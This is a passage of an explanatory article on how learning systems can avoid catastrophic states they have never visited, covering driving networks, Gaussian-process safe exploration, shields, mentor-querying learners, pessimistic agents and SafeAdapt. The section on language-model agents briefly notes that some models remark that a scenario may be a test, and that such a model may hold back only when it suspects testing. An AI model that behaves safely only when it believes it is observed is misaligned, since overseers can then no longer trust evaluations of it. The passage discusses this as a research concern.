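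Training on example hazards can generalize further if the hazards share a feature that the network can detect. The collision loss in *ChauffeurNet* penalizes overlap with any road user drawn in the network's input image, so training with cars may carry over to an unusual vehicle if the perception system draws it. The loss cannot teach the network about ice, because driving onto ice involves no overlap with another road user and the image does not show ice.

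The two kinds of success are hard to tell apart in the results for *World Engine*. The network had trained on many other cut-ins, so the one on the Shanghai test route was a new instance of a familiar hazard. *World Engine* calls it a genuine test of generalization because that exact event could not have been in the training data. The better score on ordinary scenes doesn't distinguish the two either, since further training on ordinary recordings alone produced about two thirds of that improvement.

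A more informative experiment would leave a whole type of hazard out of training. Engineers could train on generated pedestrians, red-light runners and blocked lanes, but no vehicles cutting in, and then count collisions with vehicles that cut in. Repeating this for each type of hazard would show where training on some hazards protects against others.

### Telling synthetic cases from real ones

Avoidance may also fail to carry over because the learner can tell that the training catastrophes were synthetic. Suppose the made-up rows on the line come from a simulator that leaves a faint pattern in the image. Let $m$ be 1 if the pattern is present and 0 otherwise. In case A, the formula

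$$Q(x,m) = x - 108m$$

fits every real row and the made-up row at 8 exactly. It attributes the whole loss to the pattern. At the real position 8 there is no pattern, so the estimate is 8 and the learner enters.

An obvious remedy is to simulate the harmless positions too, so that the pattern no longer predicts danger by itself. This rules out the simple formula, but not the more complicated rule that position 8 is deadly only when the pattern is present, because there are no real rows from position 8 to contradict it. Training may still favor the simpler rule that position 8 is always deadly, but the data fit both rules.

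Networks do find shortcuts of this kind. *ChauffeurNet* warns that a network which can see its car's past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. The researchers hid the past motion in half of the training examples. They also drew real and altered scenes in the same simple top-down format, which reduces the risk that a telltale pattern marks the altered ones.

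Training in photorealistic simulations can teach a driving system to treat visual flaws as a sign of danger. In *World Engine*, the images become less accurate as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path, as it often must in crashes and last-moment maneuvers. The system may therefore learn to associate the flaws with these events. Researchers could test for this by adding similar flaws to ordinary scenes and checking whether the car slows down unnecessarily.

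### Catastrophes known from text

Unlike a robot, an agent built on a language model starts with synthetic examples of catastrophes. Its training text includes accident reports, safety manuals and stories about disasters, so it can often describe barred states that it has never entered. For example, it may know that deleting a company's only backup is catastrophic without ever having deleted one.

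An agent can know that an action would cause a disaster and still take it. Text that describes disasters includes characters who cause them on purpose, and a model trained to predict that text learns to continue their stories too. The agent also has to recognize danger when it appears as an unfamiliar file path or command instead of a description of a disaster. Developers can train for this with constructed scenarios, such as an invented company whose records the agent could destroy, and reward the agent for leaving the records intact. Such training may not cover every kind of danger, so an agent trained on scenarios about deleted files should also be tested with other tools, settings and kinds of harm.

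A language model may also be better than a driving network at detecting that a scenario is artificial. Some recent models write during evaluations that the situation may be a test. If the model holds back only when it suspects a test, its caution depends on the setting, just as the −108 depends on the simulator's pattern.

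## Which assumptions can guarantee avoidance of an unsampled region

A learner's permitted experience is consistent with the barred region being either fatal or harmless, so proving that the learner will stay out requires an assumption as well as data. For example, Li and colleagues' result for pessimistic offline learners assumes that the data cover an optimal policy. Other proofs assume that some measurement worsens gradually as the learner approaches danger, that an engineer has listed everything that can happen, or that the learner can ask a competent mentor. If the assumption is false, a learner can follow its algorithm correctly and still enter a fatal region.

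### A safety margin that changes gradually

Suppose the learner on the line has a sensor that measures its safety margin $h(x)$, the number of steps from position $x$ to the nearest deadly one. The margin is 3 at position 5, 1 at position 7 and 0 at position 8. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per step, a reading at $x$ gives a lower bound at any unvisited position $x'$:

$$h(x') \ge h(x) - L\,d(x,x'),$$

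where $d$ is the distance between the two. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz continuous. The learner may enter a position only if the bound there is above zero. The table shows what a single reading of 3 at position 5 certifies under three assumptions about $L$.

| Assumed $L$ | Bound at 6 | Bound at 7 | Bound at 8 | What the learner may enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 6, 7 and 8 |
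| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 and 7 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 | nothing new |

With $L$ set to its correct value of 1, the learner never enters position 8, however many readings it takes, because even the reading at 7 gives a bound of 0 at 8. Changing the rewards doesn't affect this, since the rule doesn't use them. A value of $L$ that is too small lets the learner enter 8, which kills it, and one that is too large keeps it at its starting position. Readings of 3 at position 5 and 2 at position 6 would show that 0.5 is too small, but no set of readings can show that $L$ is large enough beyond the last position measured.

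Assuming a smooth reward does not help in the same way. In case A the reward drops by 107 between positions 7 and 8. An engineer who estimated $L = 1$ from the permitted positions would conclude that the reward at 8 is at least 6. The correct value, $L = 107$, gives a lower bound of −100 at 8, but also at every other unvisited position next to a reward of 7, so the learner could not explore at all. The method needs a quantity that deteriorates before the failure. Near a cliff, this could be the distance to the edge, but not the height of the ground, which stays the same until the edge. A trapdoor that looks and feels like solid floor may have no such quantity.

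### Exploring with a Gaussian process

Real sensors are noisy, so a learner can't take a single reading at face value. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, handle noise with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. A function called the kernel specifies how closely the values at two inputs are related, so a reading at one input also narrows the likely values nearby. For every input the process gives a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, replaces the reading in the Lipschitz rule with a cautious lower bound,

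$$l(x) = \mu(x) - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x).$$

Suppose that at position 5 the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 0.5 and $\sqrt{\beta} = 2$. The lower bound is then 2, which with $L = 1$ certifies position 6 but not 7. If further readings reduce the standard deviation to 0.2, the lower bound rises to 2.6, which also certifies position 7 but not 8.

SafeOpt starts from a few options that the engineer knows to be safe. It repeatedly tries the most uncertain option among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the whole run, it never tries an unsafe option and eventually finds one within $\epsilon$ of the best it could safely reach. It cannot reach a better option on the far side of an unsafe gap. The proof requires safe starting options, a correct Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on the noise, and a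 limit on how rough the unknown function is under the chosen kernel.

Sui and colleagues applied SafeOpt to film recommendations and to electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords, where one choice does not limit the next. A robot, however, can enter a state that it cannot safely leave. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) let their learner enter a state only if the state is safe, can be reached through safe states, and has a safe route back. They assume that actions move the learner between states without randomness, and that the learner knows where each action leads. Under these and the earlier assumptions, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner explores everything it safely can, up to the chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state.

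The researchers tested the algorithm on a height map of a 120-by-70-meter patch of Mars with a steep hill and a crater. The simulated rover could climb slopes up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit at 25. It explored more than 80 percent of the area it could safely reach. A version that did not check for a route back soon got stuck, and versions that ignored the slope limit or moved at random attempted an unsafe climb.

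The probability guarantee does not cover this experiment. The theorem sets

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ limits the function's roughness and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ readings could provide. With 100 readings, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_t = 1$, the second term alone puts the lower bound 363 standard deviations below the mean, which would leave the rover almost nowhere to go. Turchetta and colleagues used $\beta = 2$, or 1.4 standard deviations. A normally distributed value falls further below its mean than that about 8 percent of the time, although the stricter slope limit left some room for error. They also tuned the kernel until the rover was both safe and able to explore.

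That kernel relates heights over distances of about 14.5 meters. A crevasse one meter wide would violate the smoothness assumption, and with readings on either side, the model could still assign low uncertainty to the ground in between. The guarantee's $\delta$ does not include the chance that the engineer chose the wrong kernel.

### A model that leaves nothing out

An engineer who can't assume smoothness may still know what each action could lead to. Carr and colleagues built a shield for agents that observe only part of their environment, and it uses only a list of possible transitions. They prove that if the only aim is to avoid certain states, the list can include transitions that never happen, as long as it also includes every transition that can happen.

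The shield permits an action only if every listed outcome leaves the learner able to stay safe from then on. The real outcomes are a subset of the listed ones, so they are safe too. Suppose an engineer doesn't know whether the floor at position 6 is slippery, and so lists both 7 and 8 as possible results of stepping right. The shield then blocks that step. This keeps the learner safe whether or not the floor is slippery, but it also means the learner never gets from 6 to 7.

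Extra transitions do cause trouble if the shield must also keep a goal reachable. If the assumed transitions included a nonexistent ladder out of a pit, the shield would allow the agent to enter the pit. For this stronger requirement, Carr and colleagues' theorem needs the exact set of possible transitions.

The theorems also require the engineer to know which states to avoid, what the agent might observe in each state, and a starting point from which the agent can stay safe. If the engineer omits a possible slip, the shield lets the learner walk from 6 towards 7 and slide into 8. Carr and colleagues note that an equally firm guarantee is generally impossible with weaker knowledge of the model. Listing every remote possibility would not help in an open environment, because almost any action could then lead to disaster and the shield would block nearly everything.

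The guarantee also lasts only while the shield is on, as the switch-off experiments showed.

### What a learner can do when nobody answers

Smoothness helps little when every input the learner encounters is far from its experience. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that has no mentor. In each round, the learner can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit, which means following a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 per round but can lose any amount. The policy works at a familiar input, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that input.

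Suppose the task lasts $T$ rounds and every input lies at distance $T$ from the familiar one. Two environments fit the assumptions. In one, committing always earns 1, and in the other it earns $1 - LT$. With $L = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, a single commitment earns −999 in the bad environment, while abstaining throughout forgoes 1,000 in the good one. The learner can't tell which environment it is in by abstaining. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round, measured against the best choice in each round, shrinks to zero.

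Their algorithm's average loss does go to zero when the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and only where its readings do not already show that committing is harmful. It must be cautious from the start because, if extreme inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. The upper bound on the cautious algorithm's loss also grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so the result is most useful when there are few.

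### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A mentor can tell the learner what to do without either of them causing the catastrophe. But the negative result that Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 for learners that ask only occasionally holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the range of inputs into sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky action, and an answer in one section gives the learner no information about the others.

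Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and a wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of death. A learner that asks the mentor 1,000 questions covers at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it is wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of surviving every round is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have survived.

The mentor in this example follows a policy that switches arbitrarily from one section to the next. Plaut and colleagues get a guarantee by limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The learner must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that class must have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. The inputs also can't be too concentrated in any small region. If the class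 meets a stricter limit, a finite Littlestone dimension, the inputs can be arbitrary.

The remaining condition is called local generalization. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, copying it in another situation at distance $d$ adds at most $Ld$ to the risk. The learner mostly follows a policy fitted to the mentor's answers, which limits how many mistakes it makes. To limit the harm each mistake can do, it asks the mentor whenever the mentor has not chosen the proposed action in a similar enough situation.

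With two actions and $n$-dimensional inputs, the theorem limits the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the learner's to roughly $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ over $T$ rounds, and the number of questions to roughly $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Both the gap and the share of rounds with a question go to zero as $T$ grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limits for a million rounds with one dimension are a gap of 0.01 and questions in 10 percent of rounds. With ten dimensions, they are 0.52 and 72 percent, so the theorem guarantees little in a task of that length.

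In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to tasks in which actions have lasting effects and the learner must also earn reward. They compare the learner with the mentor when both start from the same state and act independently. Some earlier theory compared the two only on states the learner had reached, so a learner that entered an inescapable bad state counted as successful if it acted as well as possible there.

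Like smoothness, local generalization can fail at a sharp boundary. On the line, a mentor steps right at position 6 but not at 7. A learner that treats the two positions as similar will step right at 7 too, and die. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, measuring 3 and 3.1 millimeters. If the cancer risk jumps just above 3 millimeters, size alone is a misleading measure of similarity, and they argue that a better representation would place the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't have to construct this representation, but its detector of unfamiliar situations must be consistent with it. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so a learner with a careless mentor will be careless too.

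### Treating every unprecedented event as possibly fatal

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves a guarantee that needs no measure of similarity. Its idealized agent updates the probabilities of possible world models as it gains experience. At each step, it takes the most probable models until they account for more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models. It lets a mentor act instead if the mentor might do sufficiently better, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

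Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as entering position 8. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and let $\mu_E$ be a copy of it in which all reward stops forever once $E$ happens. The two models make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no earlier experience can make $\mu_E$ less probable relative to $\mu$. This ambiguity usually prevents a guarantee, but it makes one possible for an agent that judges actions by their worst case across the models it considers. As long as $\mu_E$ is among those models, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

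The theorem states that, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

the agent itself never causes $E$ for the first time, where $w(\mu_E)$ is the probability it initially gave to $\mu_E$. If that was one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. The true environment must be on the agent's list, and $E$ must be simple enough to compute that $\mu_E$ is on the list too. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

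The result is attractive for dangers nobody foresaw because the designers don't have to describe $E$. But if they can't describe an event, they can't easily calculate $w(\mu_E)$, so they may not know whether their $\beta$ is high enough. The mentor can still cause the event. Like other pessimistic learners, the agent will also avoid harmless novelties.

However, the agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. In general, its policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes. Computing the agent's choices is also impractical except with very simple lists of models, so the theorem describes an ideal for practical algorithms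 to approximate.

### Keeping safety through further training

A policy network that avoids danger may stop doing so after more training, as the attempted catastrophes in Pong showed. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, certify a set of network weights in advance. Any later update that stays within the set preserves the policy's safety on the original task.

The SafeAdapt method needs a function that marks every action that could lead to an unsafe state at the next step, including actions in states the learner has never visited. The function therefore covers the interior of a barred region and any second entrance. The engineer doesn't need to know the full transition rules. But the task must have finitely many states and actions, every state with an unsafe action must also have a safe one, and the starting policy must already be safe by some margin. The policy must also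 always take its most probable action.

SafeAdapt finds a box around the current weights, which sets a range for each weight. For a given box, it calculates, layer by layer, the highest and lowest value each unit in the network could produce. It makes the box as large as it can while keeping the total probability of the safe actions above a threshold in every state with an unsafe action. At position 7 on the line, staying and stepping back are safe, and the threshold is two thirds. So at least one of these safe actions must have a probability above one third, and entering 8 must have less than one third, which makes the most probable action safe. After each training update, SafeAdapt moves any weight that has left the box back to the edge of the box.

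The policy must not sample its actions, because a learner that did could satisfy the certificate and still enter state 8 on almost a third of its visits to state 7.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid games. In Frozen Lake the agent must avoid holes in the ice, and in Poisoned Apple it must collect the good apples and leave the poisoned ones. They trained a safe policy on one layout, continued training it on another, and then tested it on the first. The comparison included EWC, which discourages changes to important weights but sets no hard limit. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

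| Further training | Frozen Lake: critical states with a safe choice | Frozen Lake: safe episodes | Poisoned Apple: critical states with a safe choice | Poisoned Apple: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 93% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A critical state is one with at least one unsafe action. In Frozen Lake, unrestricted training left the policy safe in 88 percent of critical states, but the remaining mistakes were on its usual route, so nine episodes in ten were unsafe. In Poisoned Apple, the mistakes were in states the agent didn't reach. All three methods would have passed a test that only counted poisoned apples, although two of them were safe only because of the route the agent happened to take.

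In both games, SafeAdapt performed as well on the new layouts as unrestricted training. On Frozen Lake grids of up to 8 by 8, it stayed perfectly safe on the original layout, with a modest loss of performance on the new one at the largest size. The theorem does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that performs well on the new task. The calculated ranges also become looser in larger networks, which can shrink the box and limit what the agent can learn.

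The certificate doesn't cover unsafe actions that the engineer's labels miss or dangers that exist only in the new task.
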